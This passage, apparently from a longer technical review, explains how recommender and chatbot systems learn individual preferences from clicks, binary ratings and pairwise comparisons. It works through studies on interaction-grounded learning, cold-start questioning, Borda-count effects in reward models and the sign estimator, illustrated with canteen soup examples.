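People use signals differently, but these methods treat a click as the same evidence from everyone. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. In another study, people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

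In interaction-grounded learning, the system observes a user's reaction but not whether it means approval. Maghakian and colleagues' version learns what each signal means for each user by trying to predict, from the reaction alone, which item the user saw. If a reaction helps predict the item, it must depend on what the user thought of that item.

Suppose a news site shows Rosa ten articles equally often. She loves two and is indifferent to the other eight. She comments only on the two she loves, and clicks on the others out of habit.

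- When Rosa comments, the article must be one of two, so the probability of each rises from 10% to 50%.
- When she clicks, it could be any of eight, so the probability of each rises only from 10% to 12.5%.

The system counts a reaction as a real opinion if it makes the item more than twice as likely as before. By this rule, Rosa's comments count, but her clicks don't. Sven comments on everything and clicks only on what he loves, so the rule would count his clicks instead.

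The threshold of two comes from assuming that users are indifferent to more than half of what they would see if the system picked items at random. Learning that Rosa was indifferent can then at most double the probability of any one article. The method also assumes that each signal from a given user means the same thing for every item. This can easily fail, since someone might press a "sad" button both to praise a moving obituary and to criticise a badly written article.

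The rule detects strong opinions but can't tell whether they are positive or negative. An early version with only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, sometimes optimized for obviously negative reactions. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state for indifference and gave the system one signal that satisfied users never send, such as a "dislike". A strong reaction with this signal gets a negative score, and any other strong reaction gets +1.

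Many dissatisfied users won't send a dislike, so each dislike has to count for more. If a quarter of strong negative reactions include a dislike, the system scores each dislike as −4. The other three-quarters wrongly get +1, but the average score for strong negative reactions is still below zero, at −0.25.

Maghakian and colleagues first tested whether the system could learn different ways of communicating. They simulated 100 users who reacted with 100 possible words, and half of the users gave every word the opposite meaning. The system correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

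They then tested it on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The two-state version increased dislikes by 34% compared with the service's existing system, which used a reward that engineers designed by hand. The three-state version did about as well as the existing system, with no significant change in clicks, likes or dislikes. This is useful because the three-state version didn't need anyone to decide how much each signal was worth. In a separate comparison, it got more likes and fewer dislikes than a system that only maximised clicks.

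Another test used Facebook posts by five news outlets and simulated reactions from their readers. A system that maximised comments increased dissatisfaction among the readers of three outlets, while the three-state version worked well for all five groups. But the three-state version learned how each outlet's readers react as a group, so the test doesn't show how many reactions it would need from one person.

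The original algorithm had no guarantee that it would learn. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved the first such guarantee for this problem, using modified algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interactions with several steps, such as conversations. Its regret limit grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of interactions, so halving the limit on average regret takes 16 times as many interactions, compared with four times as many recommendations for CLUB.

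### Offering several options at once

A system may not need to know a user's type if it can offer something for everyone. In *PRISM*, Yang, Chen and Sanghavi (2026) study a learner that picks k of n items in each round and sees a reaction to each one. The reactions may contradict each other, because different people rank the items differently and their reactions can depend on what else is available. In the canteen, for instance, diners might accept the lentil soup less often on days when the cook also serves tomato soup.

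PRISM is the name of a condition on how much these reactions may vary. It still allows a group's preferences to go in circles, so that lentil beats tomato, tomato beats leek and leek beats lentil. Yang and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, a simple algorithm finds the best set. As in CLUB, the algorithm favours items that have done well and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. One of their limits on regret grows in proportion to:

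k² × √(n × T × log T)

A cook who chooses 3 soups out of 20 has 1,140 possible menus, but the limit depends on the number of soups, not the number of menus, so the cook can learn the best menu without trying them all. However, the result concerns one menu for everyone and doesn't show who wants which soup. A chatbot that gives one answer at a time still has to learn which answer each user wants.

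### Learning from what other people wrote

C-BPO, which Ma and colleagues developed to imitate a person's writing, also uses other people's texts as bad examples. Unlike KTO and BCO, it corrects for the overlap between those texts and what the user would have written.

C-BPO treats other people's texts as a mixture in which a share α matches the user's preferences and the rest doesn't. Suppose α is 0.4, and 80% of Tess's book reviews begin with a plot summary, compared with 50% of other people's. The 40% of other people's reviews that are like Tess's account for 32 of the 50 percentage points (0.4 × 80). The remaining 18 points come from the 60% that are unlike hers, so 30% of those begin with a summary (18 / 0.6). C-BPO therefore compares Tess's 80% with 30% instead of the 50% that BCO uses, which gives a clearer signal that she likes plot summaries.

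The training loss makes the same subtraction. Write L₊ for BCO's loss on a good example and L₋ for its loss on a bad one, without the question weights. Then:

loss = L₊(own texts) + max(0, L₋(others' texts) − α × L₋(own texts)) / (1 − α)

Each term is an average. The part in brackets estimates the loss on texts that are actually unlike the user's. With limited data, this estimate can fall below zero, which would reward the model for overfitting, so C-BPO replaces negative values with zero.

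The correction has no effect on a feature that is equally common in both sets of texts. If 90% of Tess's reviews and 90% of other people's are grammatical, the subtraction gives 90% again. The correction helps mainly with features that Tess shares with other people but uses more often.

The table shows how much the individual words in the Mistral model's texts overlapped with those in the person's own writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

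| Task | Own texts only | BCO | CoPE | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Titles of academic papers | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

C-BPO scored highest on all five tasks, though its lead over the DPO-based CoPE was small. Shared words are also a crude measure of whether a text sounds like its author.

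The results depended on whose texts served as bad examples. KTO and BCO did worse when the texts came from users similar to the target user, and C-BPO improved most when they came from very different users. With less than half of a person's history, training with 1.5 texts by others for each of the person's own did worse than training with equal numbers. Other people's texts seem to help only when the system has enough of the user's own texts to compare them with.

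Nobody had complained about any of the bad examples. The study therefore shows how to use differences between people when there are no complaints, but not how many complaints it would take to learn one person's taste.

### How many questions new users had to answer

Several recent studies report how many answers a system needs from a new user. One asks people about their preferences directly, and the others use pairwise comparisons. None uses yes-or-no ratings of single responses.

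*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that asks the user five questions before it answers. For each question, the user scores one criterion, such as a conversational tone or real-world examples, from 1 to 5 or expresses no preference. CAPE has already learned from other users which preferences tend to go together. If someone gives conversational tone a 1, it may ask next about formal definitions, and it also predicts the scores for criteria it never asks about. It can choose questions by how much information they should provide, as in the table of acceptance rates above.

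CAPE's answers achieved 80.8% of the possible improvement, where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions reached 68.5%. But a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences reached about 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 percentage points. Five well-chosen questions worked as well as six random ones.

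*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of a few typical users, called prototypes. Someone might be 70% expert and 30% beginner. The system learns the prototypes from many people's comparisons, so for a new user it has to estimate only the proportions. In the paper's theory, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the much larger number of features that describe an answer.

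One test of PAL used pairs of summaries with artificial preferences, in which most users preferred the longer summary and the rest preferred the shorter one. After 10 comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their choices, and after about 20 it predicted their choices as well as those of users in the training data. This test is easy, because a system that knew only length mattered could identify a perfectly consistent user's type from one comparison.

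*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that learns a set of features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only how much weight that person gives to each. Two other groups proposed the same design at about the same time, one calling it "reward factorisation".

The researchers simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. That makes 8,192 (2¹³) possible users, so no system could identify every one exactly from fewer than 13 comparisons. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. It adapted well with 30, and further comparisons improved it only slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two older language models that saw the same 10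 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

| Method | New users | Answers per user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | Simulated, 50 per problem | 5 scores on named criteria | 80.8% of the possible improvement, compared with 75.5% without questions |
| PAL | Artificial preferences for long or short summaries | 10 comparisons | 91.6% of choices predicted |
| Reward features | 500 simulated users | 10 comparisons | About 70% of choices predicted |
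| Reward features | Reward models that stood in for users | 50 comparisons | As good as or better than a single model for everyone in most tests |

The percentages aren't comparable across methods, because guessing would correctly predict 50% of choices in a comparison, while CAPE's scale starts from a generic answer. All the results come from simulated users or artificial preferences. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people's answers may be noisy or inconsistent, or may change over time.

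The low numbers also depend on having plenty of data from other people. Barreto and colleagues calculate a limit on the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new users. For a fixed total number of comparisons, this limit is lowest when as many people as possible give one comparison each. That doesn't guarantee that one comparison per person is enough to learn how individuals differ. In their experiments, the model still needed 10 to 30 comparisons from each new user.

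A chatbot that waits for users to volunteer ratings would take a long time to collect ten from one user. If the user rates 1–3% of its answers, as the figures from Chang and colleagues suggest, the chatbot would have to give about 330 to 1,000 answers. Many users would stop using it before then, and others never rate anything. CAPE avoids the wait by asking questions at the start, but its simulated users always replied to them.

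## Binary ratings compared with pairwise comparisons

The studies of new users mostly relied on pairwise comparisons, but people who use a real chatbot mostly leave likes and dislikes. When a system serves one person, which format needs fewer answers depends mainly on how consistently that person rates and compares. When it serves many people, the two formats can lead it to favour different outcomes, and collecting more answers won't remove the difference.

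### Errors in scoring and comparing

Two scores show which item was rated higher, so scores may seem at least as informative as comparisons. Shah and colleagues tested this on their seven tasks. They converted some workers' scores into comparisons, then measured the errors against those of workers who had compared the items directly.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
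| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| People's ages | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Relevance and taglines have no correct answers, so the figures for these two tasks measure how often workers disagreed. Comparing led to fewer errors or disagreements in every task. Ordering distances by people's numerical estimates was barely better than guessing. If people compared two distances by first estimating each one, both groups would have made the same errors, so they evidently compare distances some other way.

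Fewer errors per answer don't always lead to better final estimates. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes they lowered it only from 0.508 to 0.444, and for spelling mistakes scores did slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. The differences for piano notes and spelling mistakes are small compared with the variation between repetitions. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known, then choosing the one that works better. Tastes have no known true values, but a developer can check how often people give the same answer twice.

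*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of the experiments. The evidence that direct comparisons differed from those derived from scores was strongest for the more subjective tasks, which were ages, search results and taglines. Stronger evidence doesn't necessarily mean larger differences here, because the number of answers per task ranged from 388 to 1,000. These three tasks also had the smallest gaps in the table. People may be about as consistent when they score subjective things as when they compare them, yet favour different items depending on the method.

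### How many ratings one comparison is worth

The workers entered numbers, which carry more information than a yes or no. For binary ratings, the threshold model and the Bradley–Terry model give an estimate. Suppose one diner gives n answers about soups A and B, and the system wants to know the difference in utility. If it spends half of the answers on rating each soup, the variance of its estimate is roughly:

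(2 / n) × (1 / (p_A(1 − p_A)) + 1 / (p_B(1 − p_B)))

Here p_A and p_B are the diner's chances of accepting each soup. If the system uses all n answers for comparisons, the variance is:

1 / (n × q(1 − q))

where q is the chance that the diner prefers A. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the number of ratings that are worth one comparison.

| Acceptance rates of the two soups | Ratings worth one comparison |
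|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 4 |
| 90% and 90% | 11 |
| 99% and 99% | 101 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 181 |
| 88% and 12% | 0.7 |

Comparisons are far more efficient than ratings when the diner accepts both soups almost always or almost never, as expected from the earlier figures in bits. If the threshold lies between the two soups, the diner nearly always prefers the same one, and ratings measure the size of the gap between them better. With many soups that are each accepted half the time, the ratio in the first row falls from 4 to about 2.

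These figures assume that people are as consistent when they compare as when they rate. Ji and colleagues show how much the results depend on such assumptions. In one version of their model, only the ratings are biased. The rater exaggerates, giving an outcome with a true reward of r an average rating of r², on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 11 times as many ratings if the noise stays the same. In the worst case, halving the loss from choosing a poor action takes 16 times as many biased ratings, but only four times as many unbiased comparisons.

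That worst case involves rewards near zero. When the outcomes are all good, the same bias helps because it turns rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.64 and 0.81, which are easier to tell apart. A system that only has to pick the best of several good soups might therefore learn faster from the biased ratings.

Ji and colleagues also prove that numerical ratings can mislead a standard cautious method, no matter how many ratings it receives. The method gives lower scores to actions that people have rarely rated, but a few wildly high ratings can outweigh this penalty. Yes-or-no ratings don't have this problem, because no single rating can be extreme.

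In another version of the model, the same bias affects both formats. Ji and colleagues then find that for two actions, the number of ratings needed is less than σ²/4 times the number of comparisons, where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Even if the noise is as large as the whole scale (σ = 1), learning from ratings takes less than a quarter as many answers as learning from comparisons.

This seems to contradict the table above, where a comparison was worth at least four ratings when the two soups were equally popular, because the two results are based on different assumptions about how reliably people compare. Suppose a diner accepts soup A 60% of the time and soup B 50%. The table shows roughly how many answers it takes for the difference to become statistically significant.

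| Assumption about comparisons | Chance of preferring A | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is the difference in log-odds (0.41), as in the threshold model | 60% | 92 | 376 |
| The gap is the difference in acceptance rates (0.1), as in Ji and colleagues' model | 52.5% | 1,535 | 376 |

The ratings are identical in both rows, so they can't show which assumption is right. Only a test in which the same people rate and compare the same things could do that.

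Shah and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by not assuming how much noise each format has. For scores, the average squared error per item is d × σ_c² / n, where d is the number of items, n the number of scores and σ_c the size of the noise. For comparisons, they use a model like Bradley–Terry with bell-curve noise, and the error is also proportional to d / n. So once there are enough answers for the theory to apply, the number of answers doesn't affect which format is better. But their limits on the error are too loose to show the noise level at which the better format changes. Even in the most favourable case, the limits guarantee that comparisons are more accurate only if the noise in comparisons is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores.

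Pairwise comparisons also require choosing which pairs to compare. Suppose a canteen has 20 soups and compares them within two groups of ten, with only one pair linking the groups. Any error in that pair shifts every soup in one group relative to every soup in the other. By Shah and colleagues' formulas, the limit on the total error is almost five times as high as when the same number of comparisons is spread evenly over all pairs. Ratings avoid this problem because each soup has its own estimate.

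### When the system chooses the pairs

A system that learns as it goes can avoid uninformative pairs. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies a learner that picks two options in each round and observes which one wins. The learner's regret in that round is the best option's reward minus the average reward of the two it picked.

Comparing an excellent soup with a terrible one reveals little, since the answer is nearly certain. The paper measures this difficulty with a number κ, which equals 1 / (q(1 − q)) for the most one-sided pair. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000. Suppose each option has d features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Several earlier limits on regret over T rounds were then proportional to κ × d × √T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the new limit is:

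2 × d × √T + κ × d³

The algorithm behind it, GINOP, picks the pair that maximizes estimated total reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two options. The bonus is zero for comparing an option with itself, so early on the algorithm tends to pick two different options. As it improves, it increasingly compares good options with each other. Those comparisons are close to 50–50, which makes the answers as informative as possible, and κ disappears from the term that grows with T.

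That term matches the limit for a learner that directly observes a noisy reward for each option. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards, but this conclusion concerns the very long run. With ten features and a κ of 22,000, the second term is larger than the first for about a trillion rounds. This is only a limit, and GINOP did better than nearly all of the methods it was compared with in simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds.

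"Direct rewards" here means noisy numerical scores, not yes-or-no ratings. When people give yes-or-no ratings to one option at a time, the long-run limit on losses depends on how often they accept the best option. If they accept it 99% of the time, each rating is so predictable that the limit on lost utility is about five times as high as with comparisons. The limit on lost acceptances is low, though, because people would also have accepted most of the good alternatives. Ratings are therefore enough for a canteen that only wants to avoid complaints, but comparisons would be better if it wants to serve the diner's favourite soup.

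The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that there is one fixed reward function, and that the learner can show any pair. A chatbot that gives one answer at a time doesn't meet the last condition, or the second if its users want different things.

### Predicting real likes and dislikes

The tests of KTO against DPO provided little evidence about real ratings, because the researchers had derived the ratings from comparisons. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used feedback from users of a large Chinese AI assistant who had agreed to share their conversations. They asked 26 language models to predict whether a user had reacted well or badly to an answer. The test contained 1,000 answers with each reaction, so guessing would be right half the time.

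| Model | Correct overall | Correct on good reactions | Correct on bad reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| Model trained on users' ratings | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 models predicted too many good reactions. The researchers suggest that users often objected to long-windedness or a lack of empathy, which models detect less readily than factual errors. The model in the last row was trained on about 17,000 explicit ratings by real users and no comparisons. It was only two percentage points more accurate overall than the best untrained model, but it correctly identified many more of the bad reactions.

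Bad reactions are rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If one answer in ten would get a bad reaction, the trained model would correctly flag 7 of every 100 answers and wrongly flag 16. It's also unclear how much better any model could do. If two users would react differently to the same answer, a judge that sees only the text can't predict both reactions correctly. When Hong and colleagues had five models first infer what kind of person the user was, the models improved by an average of 4.5 percentage points, so some of the errors probably come from differences between users.

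Finer scales didn't help the models recognise bad reactions. Three of them recognised 43–59% when they scored answers on scales of four to seven points, compared with 56–65% when they chose between good and bad. Detailed scoring criteria lowered the figure further, to 20–42%.

Hong and colleagues also compared formats on 30 pairs of answers. When a language model scored each answer separately from 1 to 4, 60% of the pairs got identical scores. The scores agreed with the trained model's preference in only 13% of the pairs, against 47% for direct comparisons and 83% for human judges. Thirty pairs are too few to make these percentages precise, but tied scores are the main weakness of coarse ratings.

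GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured answers from their own model families more strongly when they compared answers directly than when they judged them one by one. In direct comparisons, they preferred their own family's answers in 75–84% of pairs. A company that replaces human feedback with a language model's judgments would have to correct for this bias.

### One hundred people and two outcomes

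When many people respond, binary ratings and pairwise comparisons can give different results even if everyone answers honestly and consistently. Suppose two canteens each have 100 diners and can serve either soup A or soup B. In canteen 1, 60 diners slightly prefer A but accept both soups, and 40 accept only B. In canteen 2, all 100 diners accept both soups, but 90 strongly prefer A and 10 prefer B.

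| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Accept A | Accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Canteen 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

In canteen 1, pairwise comparisons select A, which leaves 40 people without an acceptable lunch. Ratings select B, which is only slightly worse for the other 60. In canteen 2, comparisons select A, but ratings produce a tie, and a cook who breaks it by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of disappointing 90 people.

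The results are less clear-cut if people sometimes choose inconsistently. In canteen 1, A wins the comparisons only if each of the 60 chooses it at least 83% of the time (50 / 60), which under the Bradley–Terry model requires a utility gap of at least 1.6. With a gap of 0.5, they would choose A only 62% of the time, and B would win by about 63 votes to 37. Inconsistent choices therefore show how weak a preference is, but someone who slightly prefers A and always picks it looks the same as someone who can't stand B.

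Random variation can also break the tie in canteen 2, though slowly. Suppose the 90 accept A 99.9% of the time and B 99% of the time, and the 10 do the reverse. If everyone rates both soups once, the cook can expect 0.2 rejections of A and 0.9 of B, too few to tell the soups apart. If everyone compares the soups once, about 83 of the 100 will choose A.

Ratings also depend on how strict people are. If the 60 people in canteen 1 raised their standards and rejected B, A would lead by 60 acceptances to 40, even though nobody had changed which option they preferred. They could get the same result by pretending to dislike B. With only two options, nobody can gain by lying in a comparison.

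With three or more options, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons no longer follows the majority in each pair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite a 2023 proof that it ranks options by their Borda count, meaning how often each one beats the others overall. Suppose canteen 1 adds soup C. The 60 rank the soups A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, the wins are:

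| Soup | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 against B, 60 against C | 120 |
| B | 40 against A, 100 against C | 140 |
| C | 40 against A, 0 against B | 40 |

B now comes first, although 60 of the 100 diners still prefer A to B, and C is nobody's favourite. The alternatives that annotators see can therefore determine which answer a reward model scores highest.

### Opposite tastes that cancel out

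To serve each group separately, a system first has to discover that the groups exist. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that pairwise comparisons can't always reveal the groups if each person gives only one comparison, even with infinitely many people.

In their model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and each person has their own list of weights, β. The proof needs only one example. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −β. For any two options, let z be the difference in utility for someone in the first half. The share of people who choose the first option is:

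½ × σ(z) + ½ × σ(−z) = ½

The two terms always cancel because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so every comparison splits 50–50, whatever β is. A population split between people who love spice and people who hate it therefore produces the same data as one in which nobody cares about spice.

A choice among three options breaks the symmetry. Suppose a mild, a medium and a hot soup have spice levels of −1, 0 and 1. Half the diners multiply the spice level by a positive weight b to get their utility, and the other half multiply it by −b. If each diner picks a favourite, the share who choose the medium soup is:

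1 / (e^b + 1 + e^(−b))

When people have no feelings about spice (b = 0), 33% pick medium. The share falls to 24% when their feelings are weak (b = 1) and to 5% when they are strong (b = 3). People on both sides avoid medium, so their choices no longer cancel out.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper in econometrics by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. With unlimited users who each make one choice, the full distribution of weights is identifiable if:

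- each person picks a favourite from at least three options, following the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model;
- the options' features vary continuously in every direction around zero;
- the options people see don't depend on their weights;
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, such as its mean and variance, to determine it completely. Normal and uniform distributions pass this test.

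The third condition is likely to fail for chatbots. Experts ask technical questions and get technical answers, so the answers people see depend on who they are. The condition is closer to being met when annotators judge randomly assigned questions. The theorem also does not establish how many people a system would need in practice.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, either a comparison or a choice among three phrases. The method then alternated between guessing each user's type and training a model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality correctly predicted that personality's choices.

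| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types inferred from comparisons | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options helped most with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. But accuracy stayed far below what was possible with known types, and it fell slightly for personality 3. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information, since a choice among three carries up to 1.58 bits and a pairwise comparison at most 1.

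Another solution is to ask each person for more comparisons. One person's answers determine that person's weights if the pairs compared differ in enough independent ways. This requires at least as many different pairs as there are features, and a language model can have thousands of features.

### Strong feelings that barely count

Even when a system gives everyone the same outcome, its designers may want to know the average utility, so that they can weigh a mild benefit to many against serious harm to a few. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which comparisons produce the wrong answer. Suppose a canteen can serve soup or just bread. Of 100 diners, 70 value the soup 1 unit more than the bread, and 30 value it M units less.

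| M | Choose soup | Average utility of soup compared with bread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | −29.3 |

The soup wins every time, although the diners would be better off on average with bread. Once the 30 reject the soup almost every time, hating it more doesn't change the result, because each of them still has only one vote.

The loss from choosing the wrong option is called distortion, usually expressed as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility of the option the method picks. According to Aouad and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang reaches a similar conclusion to the earlier proofs, that comparisons don't reveal average utility in general. The best known methods guarantee only that the distortion stays within a constant factor in the worst case.

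Aouad and colleagues also show that if the options' features follow a bell curve, the standard reward model learns a weighted average of people's tastes in which the most consistent people count least. Suppose half of a chatbot's users care only about accuracy, with a weight of 4, and half care only about brevity, with a weight of 1. On average, users weight accuracy four times as heavily as brevity. But when the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, the standard model learns a ratio of only about 1.8 to 1.

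This counts as an error only if consistent answers indicate strong feelings. Someone may choose the shorter answer every time because length is easy to judge, without caring much about it. Comparisons can't distinguish strong feelings from easy judgments, so averaging utilities requires assuming that one person's units can be added to another's.

### The sign estimator

To correct the bias, Aouad and colleagues change how the reward model learns. Their sign estimator looks for the utilities u that maximise the average of:

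(2Y − 1) × sign(u(x₁) − u(x₂))

Y is 1 if the person preferred x₁ and 0 otherwise. Each comparison adds 1 to the score if the utilities put the two answers in the same order as the person did and subtracts 1 if they don't, no matter how far apart the utilities are. The standard loss also rewards the model for matching the exact percentage of people who prefer each answer, which mixed populations distort.

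The method assumes that people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. If the average person is indifferent between two answers, the votes split evenly. If the average person prefers x₁, the whole distribution shifts toward x₁, and x₁ gets a majority. Under this assumption, the majority's choice always has the higher average utility. The users who care about accuracy or brevity meet the condition because two equal groups are always symmetric around their midpoint. With enough data, the sign estimator would therefore recover the ratio of 4 to 1.

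The diners choosing between soup and bread don't meet this condition, because 70 of them are slightly above the average and 30 are far below. Like the standard method, the sign estimator picks the soup because the majority prefers it, so it doesn't protect a minority that would suffer badly from that choice.

With n comparisons, the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Earlier methods that made equally few assumptions had errors proportional to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, so with ten features, halving their error would take 1,024 times as much data.

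Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. The simulated people gave their probabilities of preferring one chatbot answer to another across 43,834 pairs. The researchers used these probabilities to estimate each simulated person's utilities, which they treated as the true ones. They then trained reward models on comparisons sampled from the simulated people.

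With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and the true average tastes was 63° with the standard method and 41° with the sign estimator. An angle of 0° means a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The share of pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order fell from about 12–13% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than methods that sorted users into two, three or five types, although those methods used information about which answers came from the same person.

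The simulated people's tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its main assumption. But the simulated people may have disagreed less than real people do. On a typical pair of answers, two of them differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer the first. When the researchers exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. The later conference version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately on real human feedback.

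### Which limits apply to ratings

Chidambaram and colleagues don't discuss ratings, but their proof also applies to ratings if people's thresholds can differ. The problem with the chilli soup can then affect the whole menu. If half the diners love spice (a weight of 3) and are lenient (a threshold of −2), while the other half hate it (−3) and are strict (+2), every soup gets 50% approval, however spicy it is.

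If everyone has the same threshold and the system knows it, ratings can reveal how strongly people feel even when comparisons can't. With a threshold of −2 and diners split evenly between liking and disliking spice, the hot soup gets 84% approval if their feelings are weak (b = 1) and 63% if they are strong (b = 3). Comparisons would show 50% in both cases. Real users don't share a threshold, but a company could estimate how much thresholds vary by having the same people rate several answers. The theorem about choices among three options doesn't show whether a third button, such as "love it", would help in the same way.

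Ratings also give people with strong feelings too little influence. If diners accept the soup whenever they like it better than bread, its approval rate is the same 51.2% as in the comparison. Ratings can also fail where comparisons succeed. Suppose soup A is 3 units above everyone's threshold, while soup B is 10 units above it for 90 diners and 1 unit below it for the other 10. A gets 95% approval and B gets 93%, so ratings choose A, although B's average utility relative to the threshold is 8.9 and A's is 3. In a comparison, B would win by about 90 votes to 10. Even if the 90 loved B ten times as much, its approval would still be 93%. The distortion results that Aouad and colleagues describe are about comparisons, so they don't limit how bad a choice made from ratings alone can be.

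The idea behind the sign estimator partly applies to binary ratings. If utilities and thresholds are jointly symmetric around their averages, most people accept an outcome exactly when its average utility is above the average threshold. Majority ratings can then separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, but they can't rank two soups that most people accept. The raters must also be representative of all users. If dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, a method that follows the majority of ratings can reject an outcome that most users like.
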